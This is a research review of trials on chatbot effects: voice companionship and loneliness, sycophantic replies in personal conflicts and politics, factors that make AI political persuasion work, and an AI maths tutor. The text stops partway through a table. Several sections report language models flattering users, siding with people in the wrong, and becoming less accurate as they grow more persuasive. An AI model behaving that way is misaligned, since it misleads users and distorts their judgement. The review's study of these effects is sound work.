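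The researchers later revised the paper as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. An online research catalogue's summary of the new version reports no main effects of the assigned conditions on the outcomes. Developers should therefore not rely on the earlier finding that voice protects people from loneliness or dependence. The trial also does not show that voice is harmless, because it could have missed a small overall effect in either direction.

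### Heavy use and worse outcomes

Heavier use of the chatbot was more consistently linked to worse outcomes in both papers. The correlation between total time using the chatbot and change in socialisation was −0.217, so time accounted for about 5% of the variation in how people's social contact changed. The heaviest users also became significantly more dependent on the chatbot and reported more problematic use.

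Participants chose how long to talk, so this is not a result of the randomisation. Someone whose friends are away may socialise less and have more time for a chatbot, even if the chatbot has no effect on their friendships. People who socialised less before the trial used ChatGPT slightly more during it (a correlation of −0.09). *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. The study suggests that loneliness may lead people to turn to chatbots for company, and that doing so may then make them lonelier.

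The same problem affects comparisons between conditions at high levels of use. Among people who used the chatbot for longer, those with the neutral voice socialised less and reported more problematic use than those who typed. But participants were randomly assigned to a version of the chatbot, not to an amount of use, and different kinds of people may become heavy users of each version. To estimate the effect of time spent with the chatbot, researchers would have to assign that time randomly, for instance by limiting some participants to five minutes a day and asking others to use it for thirty.

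A somewhat stronger finding about vulnerable users is that, among those who began with high dependence or problematic use, scores fell more with the engaging voice than with text. Extreme scores tend to move towards the average on a second measurement, but this should happen in both groups, so it would not by itself explain the difference. The starting scores also weaken this finding, because they were taken after people had already used their assigned chatbot for a week.

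### What OpenAI's usage records add

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* pairs the trial with an analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use. OpenAI's researchers wrote 25 classifiers, which are prompts for a language model to check whether a conversation contains a particular emotional cue, such as a pet name or a request for comfort. They ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations without any person reading the conversations.

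In a preliminary set of 398,707 conversations, most emotional cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. But when the trial assigned people to voice or text, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice users showed more emotional cues, and the chatbot's replies contained more of them in the text condition than in either voice condition. The researchers explain the difference by suggesting that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. The trial's set tasks, and most participants' unfamiliarity with voice mode, may also have made their conversations less emotional than those of people who use voice by choice.

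The records are more useful for finding rare users. The researchers followed people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day. Emotional cues were more common in their conversations than in those of a random sample of voice users, in some cases more than twice as common. Even among about 6,000 of these heavy users, most showed a given cue in almost none of their conversations, while a few showed it in over half. A trial with 109 people in each condition would include very few such users.

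The researchers also tracked heavy users over time and found that emotional cues mostly stayed level or became less common, but increased for a small group. They could not tell from the records whether the chatbot caused the increase or something changed in those people's lives. In an OpenAI survey that received 4,076 replies, heavy users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, although most people in both groups did not. The survey may have missed many of the people the researchers most wanted to reach, because it appeared only on the ChatGPT website and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

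### The developer's role

OpenAI's participation made it much easier to run the trial on a real product. The company could change the instructions behind Advanced Voice Mode, configure each account for its condition, and measure how much people used the chatbot without relying on their memory. Participants agreed to have their conversations analysed, so the researchers could check 31,857 conversations for differences between conditions. The engaging voice, for example, expressed more emotion than the neutral one, but users did not clearly respond with more emotion of their own.

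The arrangement also meant that OpenAI helped evaluate its own product. Four of the 11 researchers named on the trial paper worked there, and OpenAI and MIT designed, ran and analysed the trial together. OpenAI's own staff analysed the usage records, and the MIT researchers advised on the survey questions. The teams pre-registered their research questions and hypotheses, and OpenAI published its classifier prompts, but outsiders cannot rerun the classifiers on the same private conversations.

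Both papers report that heavy users had worse outcomes, so there is little sign that the company suppressed bad news. Researchers' freedom to choose an analysis is a more practical concern, because the favourable result for voice in the first version depended heavily on adjusting for time. If the researchers had published the unadjusted estimates alongside the adjusted ones, readers could have seen this.

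## Chatbots that agree with the user

Kirk and colleagues could not tell whether people responded to their warm chatbot's friendliness or to its agreement with them, because the two increased together. Two other research programmes varied agreement directly. Both used GPT-4o, and they share some researchers, but they compared the agreeable chatbot with different alternatives, which explains much of the apparent difference between their results.

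### Approval compared with condemnation

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about conflicts between people. They first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. The researchers then ran three pre-registered experiments on how such replies affect people.

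In one experiment, 804 people imagined they had written one of four such posts. Half read a reply based on GPT-4o's own answer that they were not in the wrong, and half read a version rewritten to give the forum's case against them. Another experiment repeated this with 801 people and also varied whether they were told that the reply came from a person or an AI. In the live experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

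The earlier preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gives the instructions for the live chatbots. One version had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

The table shows how many points higher or lower people's ratings were with the affirming replies than with the critical ones. Trust ratings ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7. The rating for willingness to repair the relationship combined responses to three statements, about apologising, making things better and changing oneself.

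| Outcome | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | 2.07 | 1.55 | 1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Intention to return | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.61 |

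All of these differences remained significant after correcting for the number of outcomes. The confidence intervals in the live experiment imply effect sizes of roughly 0.6 for feeling in the right and 0.26 for willingness to repair. Participants gave these ratings minutes after a conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologised to anyone.

In the experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues also wrote each reply in both a friendly and a machine-like style, which helps separate the effect of agreement from that of warmth. The style had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. People rated a reply lower when they were told that an AI had written it than when they thought a person had, but it influenced their judgement about as much.

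### Why the live effects were smaller

The paper gives each difference in points and as a percentage of the critical group's average, so the groups' averages can be roughly reconstructed. Among people who imagined a conflict in the first experiment, those who read criticism scored about 3.3 for feeling in the right and those who read affirmation about 5.3. In the live experiment, the averages were about 4.2 and 5.2. The affirmed groups scored nearly the same in both experiments, and the gap shrank because people whose chatbot criticised them still thought fairly well of their own conduct. People know much more about their own disputes than about one described in a short post, and they have more reason to defend themselves.

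Willingness to repair the relationship followed a different pattern. The critical groups averaged around 5 in both experiments, while the affirmed groups averaged about 3.7 for imagined conflicts and 4.4 for real ones. People may want to make up with a real friend or partner even when a chatbot tells them they did nothing wrong.

The live experiment also used different conflicts. The researchers chose ambiguous, low-stakes situations, such as excluding someone, and screened out 881 of the 1,713 people they recruited, mostly or entirely because those people could not recall a conflict very similar to one of the examples. No forum had judged these conflicts, so someone who came away feeling more in the right may have been right. The claim that sycophancy distorts judgement therefore has better support from the imagined conflicts than from the real ones.

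### A neutral chatbot as the comparator

The 1.03-point difference in the live experiment is between people whose chatbot approved of their behaviour and people whose chatbot condemned it. A neutral chatbot might have left people at 5.2, which would mean that condemnation produced the whole effect, or at 4.2, which would mean that affirmation did. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral arm and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. News coverage can obscure this detail. For example, PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* described the critical reply as "a neutral response that challenged their behavior".

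*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five pre-registered studies with 3,075 people. The studies mainly compared sycophantic AI with neutral AI, to isolate the effect of affirmation.

The sycophantic chatbot needed only a system prompt. For the neutral chatbot, GPT-4o wrote a reply without instructions about taking sides, and a second request to the model then removed any validating language. The challenging chatbot used the neutral one's prompt plus a hidden exchange in which a user asked the model to point out flaws and contradictions. All three had the same instructions on tone and format, and participants' ratings of how much each chatbot validated or challenged them differed as intended. The extra editing could still have made the neutral replies less warm as well as less approving.

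Single conversations had modest effects. People who discussed a personal problem with the sycophantic chatbot rated its emotional support higher than other people rated the neutral chatbot's (d = 0.54), but ratings of practical advice did not differ significantly (d = 0.07). In a separate study of 592 people, those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

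### Three weeks of advice

In the main trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. Each week they rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one (d = 0.19, adjusted p = 0.034). By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family.

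Advice-seeking was the only one of four primary outcomes that differed significantly between the sycophantic and neutral arms. The other three were feeling understood by other people, rating oneself above others, and intellectual humility, meaning willingness to accept that one might be wrong. The estimated effect on humility was almost zero (d = 0.01). One significant result out of four could be due to chance, so the finding needs replication.

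People with the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 with the neutral one (d = 0.20, adjusted p = 0.022). The researchers pre-registered this measure as exploratory. They adjusted the p-value for comparisons between several arms but not for the number of outcomes, so the difference could be due to chance. Time spent with other people did not differ (d = −0.03).

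The difference may also have arisen because the neutral chatbot raised satisfaction, perhaps by giving people advice that helped them get on with others. The researchers found that the sycophantic chatbot's advice was less considerate of other people and more focused on the user. The no-AI arm could have helped test this explanation, but its members answered only the first and last surveys, while the researchers tracked satisfaction over the weeks in between.

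Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people became less satisfied because the chatbot made them feel almost as understood as the people in their lives did. Participants in the neutral arm felt more understood by people than by the chatbot, with a gap of 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic arm. In a statistical analysis, this narrowing accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. However, the researchers did not randomise how understood people felt. Someone who fell out with a friend during the trial might report both a smaller gap and lower satisfaction, whichever chatbot they used.

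Dropout is less of a concern. In the chatbot arms, 84.3% of people completed all 12 sessions, and the researchers found no significant difference in dropout between conditions. Judging by the statistics they report, that test probably compared only the three chatbot arms. In the no-AI arm, where people had much less to do, 90% completed both surveys, so comparisons with that arm are less reliable.

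### How the comparator changes the result

After their conversations in the three-week trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging chatbot, but not significantly more certain than people with the neutral one. Without the neutral arm, this result would have looked like evidence that sycophancy makes people more certain. The full comparison suggests that much of the difference came from the challenging chatbot making people less certain, although the trial could have missed a small effect of affirmation.

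Ibrahim and colleagues ran a further experiment, closer to the earlier work on conflicts, to test whether people had become less satisfied because the sycophantic chatbot had turned them against friends and relatives. They had 1,099 people discuss a conflict in a single conversation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

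Together with Cheng and colleagues' results, this suggests that criticism produced a good part of the effect in the live experiment. The evidence is indirect, because one experiment measured whether people blamed the other person and another measured whether they felt they were in the right, and people can feel justified without blaming anyone. If some people also took the neutral replies as approval, both groups received some affirmation, and the comparison would understate the effect of affirmation.

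The comparison with condemnation shows that a chatbot's verdict can change how people see their own behaviour within one conversation, but not that affirmation leaves them worse off than an even-handed reply would. The critical version also raised the other person's perspective much more often than the sycophantic one, which did so in fewer than 10% of its replies. A developer might therefore get some of the benefit by prompting users to think about the other person, without telling them they behaved badly. Bo and colleagues' programming study has a similar limitation. The comparison chatbot corrected students' mistakes, so the results cannot show how much sycophancy hurt and how much correction helped.

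Comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one isolates the effect of affirmation better than comparing it with a critical one, but it doesn't measure any benefits of criticism. For example, a trial with only sycophantic and neutral chatbots could not show whether a critical chatbot makes people more willing to apologise when they should, which would be a reason to build one.

Neither programme compared a current assistant with a somewhat less agreeable version of it, which is the choice a developer is most likely to face. Cheng and colleagues gave the conversation histories from the live experiment to GPT-4o and GPT-5, and both endorsed users' actions at rates much closer to the sycophantic version's than to the critical version's. The sycophantic version is therefore a fair stand-in for those products, but companies are unlikely to replace them with a chatbot that condemns its users.

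### Political opinions and overconfidence

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested the effects of chatbots agreeing with users on political topics in three experiments with 3,285 people and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. Comparing the two chatbots only with each other would combine both effects and overstate what agreement does. The preprint had not been peer reviewed when PsyPost covered it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

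The researchers also examined which parts of the replies mattered, and concluded that the one-sided selection of facts changed people's attitudes while validation made the chatbot enjoyable. If they are right, a developer could give users a fairer account of the evidence and keep much of what they enjoy about an agreeable chatbot, but removing compliments would do little to reduce extreme opinions if the chatbot still selected facts to suit the user.

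Greater certainty is sometimes justified, since some people begin with too little confidence in a correct view. But a sycophantic chatbot's agreement is weak evidence that a view is correct. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking whether films are getting longer or whether they are getting shorter. A chatbot is likely to say yes to either question, so people who become more confident after hearing its answer have learned little about films.

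Rathje and colleagues also found that sycophantic chatbots led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind after three weeks, relative to a neutral chatbot (d = 0.06). The estimate was somewhat larger when participants compared themselves with specific people in their lives, but still not significant (d = 0.11, p = 0.08). The studies differed in topic, duration, comparison condition and when they asked the questions, so their different results do not show that the effect on self-image fades.

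### Why ratings are a poor guide to benefit

In every experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred the replies that made them less willing to repair a relationship. This is unsurprising when the alternative is a chatbot that tells them they behaved badly. Ibrahim and colleagues included a gentler alternative. They had 500 people try all three unlabelled chatbots for three turns each and then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic version received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

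People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose another version to say that theirs gave the most useful advice. This suggests that training a model on these choices would reward it for making users feel understood. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, which users had liked in testing, had a similar problem.

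Users also have trouble noticing when a chatbot sides with them. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 7% of people who used the affirming version spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% who said this of the critical version. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. People can hardly rate a chatbot lower for bias they do not notice, and in a personal conflict they have only their own account to check it against.

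In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire from 877 people's ratings of chatbot conversations. It measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. Obsequiousness was associated with unfavourable views of the chatbot and excitement with favourable ones, while the results for uncritical agreement were mixed. A developer who relied on user ratings might therefore remove the obvious flattery but leave the uncritical agreement.

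Waiting longer before asking users for their opinion of a chatbot would not necessarily make their ratings less misleading. It could help in some cases, since the appeal of Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbot faded over repeated sessions. But in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, users felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, and this feeling grew faster in the sycophantic arm than in the neutral one.

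### Affirmation as comfort

Affirmation may also do some good. People who turn to a chatbot after an argument may want comfort more than a verdict, and in the three-week trial, people felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to either of the others. Feeling better has some value even if it doesn't last. Over the three weeks, the researchers found no difference in emotional wellbeing between the chatbots.

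A chatbot can comfort someone without agreeing with what they did, for example by acknowledging that they are hurt without saying they were right to shout. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sycophancy about facts, judgements and feelings. In the experiments with imagined conflicts, a friendly style did not change how far people felt in the right, which suggests that developers can separate comfort from agreement. But Rehani and colleagues found that people tended to see sycophantic chatbots as empathetic, so a version that withholds agreement may seem less caring even when its tone is kind.

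Both research programmes also focused on situations where affirmation was likely to do harm. The imagined conflicts came from people whom forum users had judged to be in the wrong, and Ibrahim and colleagues wrote their topics around arguably unwise actions, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. This makes harm easier to detect, but the results don't show the average effect across everything people discuss with a chatbot. Someone who wrongly blames themselves for the end of a relationship might benefit from hearing that they did nothing wrong, and neither programme set out to study such people.

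## Model size, training and prompts in political persuasion

Rathje and colleagues concluded that sycophantic chatbots shift people's political attitudes more through a one-sided selection of facts than through validation. A much larger research programme tested what makes a chatbot persuasive when a developer sets out to change people's minds. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues. Their three experiments had 42,357 participants, all adults in the UK, or 76,977 if people who took part in more than one experiment are counted each time.

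### Measuring a change of opinion

Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with three statements about a randomly chosen issue, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The treatment group then had a typed conversation of 2 to 10 turns with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the same statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final opinions, so an effect of 9 points means that people who talked to the chatbot ended, on average, 9 points closer to its position than the control group.

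The researchers adjusted for each person's starting opinion, which makes the estimates more precise. The assigned chatbot cannot affect that opinion, unlike the time that Fang and colleagues adjusted for. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of people dropped out after assignment, with some signs that dropout differed between conditions. The main results held when the researchers assumed that everyone who dropped out had kept their original opinion.

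### Testing many choices at once

Like Kirk and colleagues, the researchers used a factorial design, meaning they randomised several features separately. They randomised which model each person talked to, which persuasion strategy its prompt described and whether the model received information about the person. In the later experiments, they also randomised whether the model had extra training for persuasion.

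The researchers had enough conversations to measure small effects. Their largest single test of personalisation used about 25,600 conversations and had a standard error of 0.20 points.

The table shows how much each design choice changed the persuasive effect, in points on the 0–100 scale.

| Design choice | Change in persuasion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute, all models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
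| Ten times more training compute, open models only | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 | 2.91 to 4.09 |
| Reward model selects replies, open models | 2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 |
| Reward model selects replies, commercial models | 0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 |
| Training on persuasive conversations, open models | 0.26 | −0.17 to 0.69 |
| Information prompt instead of basic prompt | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
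| Personalisation | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |

### Larger models

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, and it increases with both the model's size and the amount of text it is trained on. The researchers randomly assigned people to models, so they could measure how persuasive each model was. They could not randomise a model's size, and large models differ from small ones in other ways. To reduce this problem, they gave the open models the same basic training in conversation, and persuasion still increased with compute. Among commercial models, which developers had trained in different and undisclosed ways, persuasion rose by an estimated 0.32 points for each tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The compute figures for those models are also outsiders' estimates.

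Hackenburg and colleagues predict that, if the trend continues in a straight line, a model with ten times the compute of the leading models of 2025 would be 1.59 points more persuasive, compared with a baseline of 10.6. Their results for individual open models suggest that the trend may flatten. The smallest model had an effect of 1.24 points, and one with about 23 times its compute had an effect of 5.44. Between the two largest models, a nearly sixfold increase in compute raised the effect only from 7.95 to 8.70. But a curve did not fit the results significantly better than a straight line, so the flattening is uncertain.

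### Training for persuasion

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by more than the predicted effect of a tenfold increase in compute. Before any persuasion training, the August 2024 version had an effect of 8.62 points and the March 2025 version 11.76. The 3.50-point difference in the table is an average across all the conditions in which the third experiment used them. The researchers believe the two versions were the same size and attribute the difference to OpenAI's post-training, although outsiders cannot check what else changed. An update to a commercial chatbot can therefore make it considerably more persuasive, whether or not the developer intended this.

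The researchers also tried two methods of training for persuasion. Training open models to imitate conversations that had changed people's minds had no detectable effect. The more successful method used a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. The chatbot drafted several replies at each turn, and the reward model chose among them.

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model by 51%, from 5.93 to 8.97 points, which is about the same as the effect of the August 2024 GPT-4o. Small open models can run on a laptop, so safeguards on the largest commercial systems would not stop someone from building a persuasive chatbot. Commercial models gained much less from the reward model. The researchers suggest that these models' draft replies are more alike, so the reward model has less variety to choose from.

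### Prompts and personal data

The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The others described strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or deep canvassing, a political campaigners' term for drawing out the person's views before arguing. The information prompt, which told the model to present many facts and pieces of evidence, had the largest effect, at 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt.

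In the first conversation of the first experiment, however, a prompt based on parliamentary debates scored slightly higher than the information prompt. The experiments tested how well language models carry out each strategy, not how well the strategy works in general. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that stories and attentive listening may be less persuasive from a machine if people think it lacks empathy.

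The small effect of personalisation is relevant to fears about microtargeting, in which campaigns tailor messages to individuals. The personalised chatbots were given each person's starting opinion and their explanation of it, and in the later experiments the persuasion training also used details such as age and party. No method of personalisation increased persuasion by as much as one point. However, participants whose chatbots were not personalised also revealed their views as they talked, so those chatbots could adapt their arguments as well. The experiments therefore measured the effect of having personal data in advance, which may be much smaller than the effect of responding to what someone says.

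### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the chatbots' claims were true. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and a version with web search rated each from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The average rating was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for accuracy.

The information prompt made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this prompt, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the figures were 56% and 70% in the second experiment, and 72% and 82% in the third.

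The next table compares changes in persuasion, in points, with changes in the share of accurate claims, in percentage points.

| Design choice | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 | −12.53 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | −2.22 |
| Reward model, commercial models in the third experiment | 0.80 | −0.30 (not significant) |
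| Training on persuasive conversations, open models | 0.26 (not significant) | 4.89 |
| Instruction to use made-up information, one large Llama model | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

The paper says that the methods that increased persuasion "systematically decreased factual accuracy". This is true of the newer GPT-4o, the reward model on open models, and the information prompt on the most persuasive models. But the reward model made commercial models slightly more persuasive with no detectable loss of accuracy, and larger open models were more persuasive and more accurate than smaller ones. Developers can therefore expect accuracy to fall when they push a model to produce more facts, but not with every change that makes it more persuasive.

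False claims do not seem to make chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. This test is weak because the instruction reduced accuracy by only 2.51 percentage points. Across all conditions, though, chatbots that made more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy may be a by-product of asking a model for more facts than it can reliably supply. If so, a developer might be able to make a chatbot more accurate without making it less persuasive, which a trial could test directly.

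To estimate what someone could achieve by combining the methods, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations of features. The average effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among people who had initially disagreed with the chatbot's position, it was 26.1 points. The chatbots made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with 5.6 overall, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%. Multiplying these averages suggests that people in these conversations read nearly seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in a typical conversation, and about three times as many accurate ones.

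These figures depend on an AI fact-checker. Two professional fact-checkers reviewed 198 messages, and their average accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with the AI's. However, the researchers chose messages spread evenly from inaccurate to accurate, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a typical sample would. The correlation could also be high even if the AI were consistently too harsh or too lenient. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 GPT-4o, so the check did not test whether the AI judged newer models equally well. If those models cite more obscure facts, some of their apparent inaccuracy could come from claims that are hard to verify rather than false.

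### Whether more claims cause more persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that chatbots persuade people largely by giving them a lot of information. Prompts that led to more claims tended to be more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.77 (interval 0.09 to 0.99). Their July 2025 preprint gives 0.76 (0.05 to 0.99). The interval is wide because there were only eight prompts, each tested in a handful of conversation rounds. On average, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (0.23 to 0.38).

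The researchers assigned prompts at random, so the prompts caused the differences in persuasion. But they did not assign the number of claims. A prompt that asks for evidence may also make replies longer, more confident or better organised, and any of these could change people's minds. Testing whether the number of claims explains the differences would require versions of a chatbot that make different numbers of claims but are otherwise as similar as possible.

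The results for the reward model suggest that the number of claims is only part of the explanation. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models' replies. At 0.30 points per claim, that would increase persuasion by about 0.35 points, but the actual increase was 2.32 points. Claims may matter more for open models, which could explain some of the gap. The rest would have to come from other features of the replies the reward model selected. In a separate analysis, the researchers estimated that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

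### After a month

The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again a month later. GPT-4o's effect had fallen from 8.80 to 3.17 points for people's first conversation (36% remained) and from 8.99 to 3.75 points for their second (42% remained).

Some participants in that experiment read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The message was initially 2.94 points less persuasive than a conversation, but after a month its effect was 3.00 points, almost the same as the conversation's. A large advantage immediately after a session may therefore disappear within weeks. The researchers ran the follow-up before they had built the reward model, so it did not test whether the extra persuasion from that method lasts.

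### Paid participants and one-sided conversations

The participants came from Prolific and did not represent the UK population. The researchers report that weighting the results to match the census on age, sex and education made little difference. They also cite earlier studies in which people in online and representative samples responded similarly to persuasive messages. They argue that the methods would probably rank the same elsewhere, even if the size of the effects differed. This is a reasonable argument for the UK, but weighting British participants cannot show how people in other countries would respond.

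Payment is a bigger problem for predicting effects outside a study. Participants could collect their fee after two turns but stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes, which suggests that they found the conversations interesting. But they had signed up for a paid study, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that few people may choose to have long, fact-filled political arguments with a chatbot in daily life. A design that is less persuasive per conversation could have more influence overall if people talk to it more often.

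Participants may also have changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers wanted. This would inflate the measured effect of a chatbot relative to the control group, which nobody tried to persuade. Comparisons between two persuasive chatbots should be less affected, because participants in both arms had the same reason to please the researchers.

Each chatbot also argued for only one side, and no participant heard a second chatbot argue the opposite. During an election campaign, people hear from both sides, so some of the effects could cancel out. The set of issues was politically balanced, so the results do not depend on chatbots favouring the left or the right.

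### Later experiments with expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, was first released in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Newer models, all with the information prompt, were 4.6 points more persuasive than elite competitive debaters (3.1 to 6.1) and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers (4.3 to 7.5). These results compare AI with the people it might replace, but developers cannot use them to choose between designs.

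One of the experiments compared designs by limiting some of the chatbots to the message length and speed of a human debater. Their replies averaged 55 words instead of 294 and arrived after about 92 seconds instead of less than one. The unrestricted chatbots were 4.2 points more persuasive (2.8 to 5.5) than the restricted ones, which were no more persuasive than coached human debaters. The restriction reduced the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

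This is closer to a direct test of whether information drives persuasion, but the experiment changed length and speed together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The earlier estimate of 0.30 points per claim predicts a difference of about 7.5 points, but the actual difference was 4.2. Extra claims may add less once a conversation already contains many.

Participants were also poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. Developers therefore cannot expect user complaints to reveal that a more persuasive version is less truthful.

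Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, in a follow-up they had not pre-registered. Among those who responded, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3). The researchers argue that an effect lasting this long is unlikely to come only from participants trying to please them.

In the last experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence, each compared with a conversation about something else. The AI's prompt emphasised what a donation would achieve, because the researchers had previously found this to be an effective way to get people to act. They had also found that the fact-heavy conversations that change opinions most are less effective at getting people to take political action, so the design that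 changes opinions most may not be the best at getting people to sign a petition.

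## Two versions of an AI mathematics tutor

The trials of warmth, sycophancy and persuasion mostly measured what people thought or felt. A trial at a large high school in Turkey measured what pupils could do, first with an AI tutor and then without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared an ordinary GPT-4 chat interface, a version built to give hints instead of answers, and no AI. The trial therefore tested the effects of both the tutor's design and access to AI. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, and an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the prompts and results in detail.

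### Classes, lessons and prompts

Nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 took part in autumn 2023. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher first reviewed a topic. Pupils then worked through practice problems with their notes, their textbook and any AI their trial arm allowed, before taking an exam without help. Each exam problem tested the same idea as a practice problem. Practice and exam scores both counted towards pupils' grades, which gave them a reason to take the exam seriously but also to get the practice answers by any means.

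The researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils, and each class stayed in its arm for all four sessions. A computer program allocated the classes at random, keeping the arms balanced and working within the timetable and the supply of 52 laptops. The school already places pupils in classes at random, except for honours classes, which the researchers left out of their main analysis. That analysis covered 839 pupils: 320 with no AI, 242 with the ordinary chat and 277 with the tutoring version.

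Assigning pupils to arms by class makes it harder for pupils in different arms to share a chatbot. But pupils in the same class have the same teacher and the same disruptions, so their scores are not independent. The main analysis allows for this by treating the class as the unit of randomisation. Because there were only about 43 classes, the trial is less precise than if the 839 pupils had been assigned individually.

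The prompt for the ordinary chat contained the practice problem and told GPT-4 to help the pupil solve it and to follow the pupil's instructions carefully. The prompt for the tutoring version told GPT-4 never to give the full solution, to ask for the pupil's work before helping, and to start with as little information as possible. Teachers at the school also wrote material for each problem, including a correct solution and a list of likely mistakes with advice on how to respond. For example, the prompt for a problem about parallel lines included a note that pupils might misread the slope of the original line as 2 instead of 2/3.

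### Practice scores and exam scores

The table shows average scores out of 100. The score for each AI version is the average score without AI plus that version's estimated effect.

| Outcome | No AI | Ordinary chat | Tutoring version |
|---|---|---|---|
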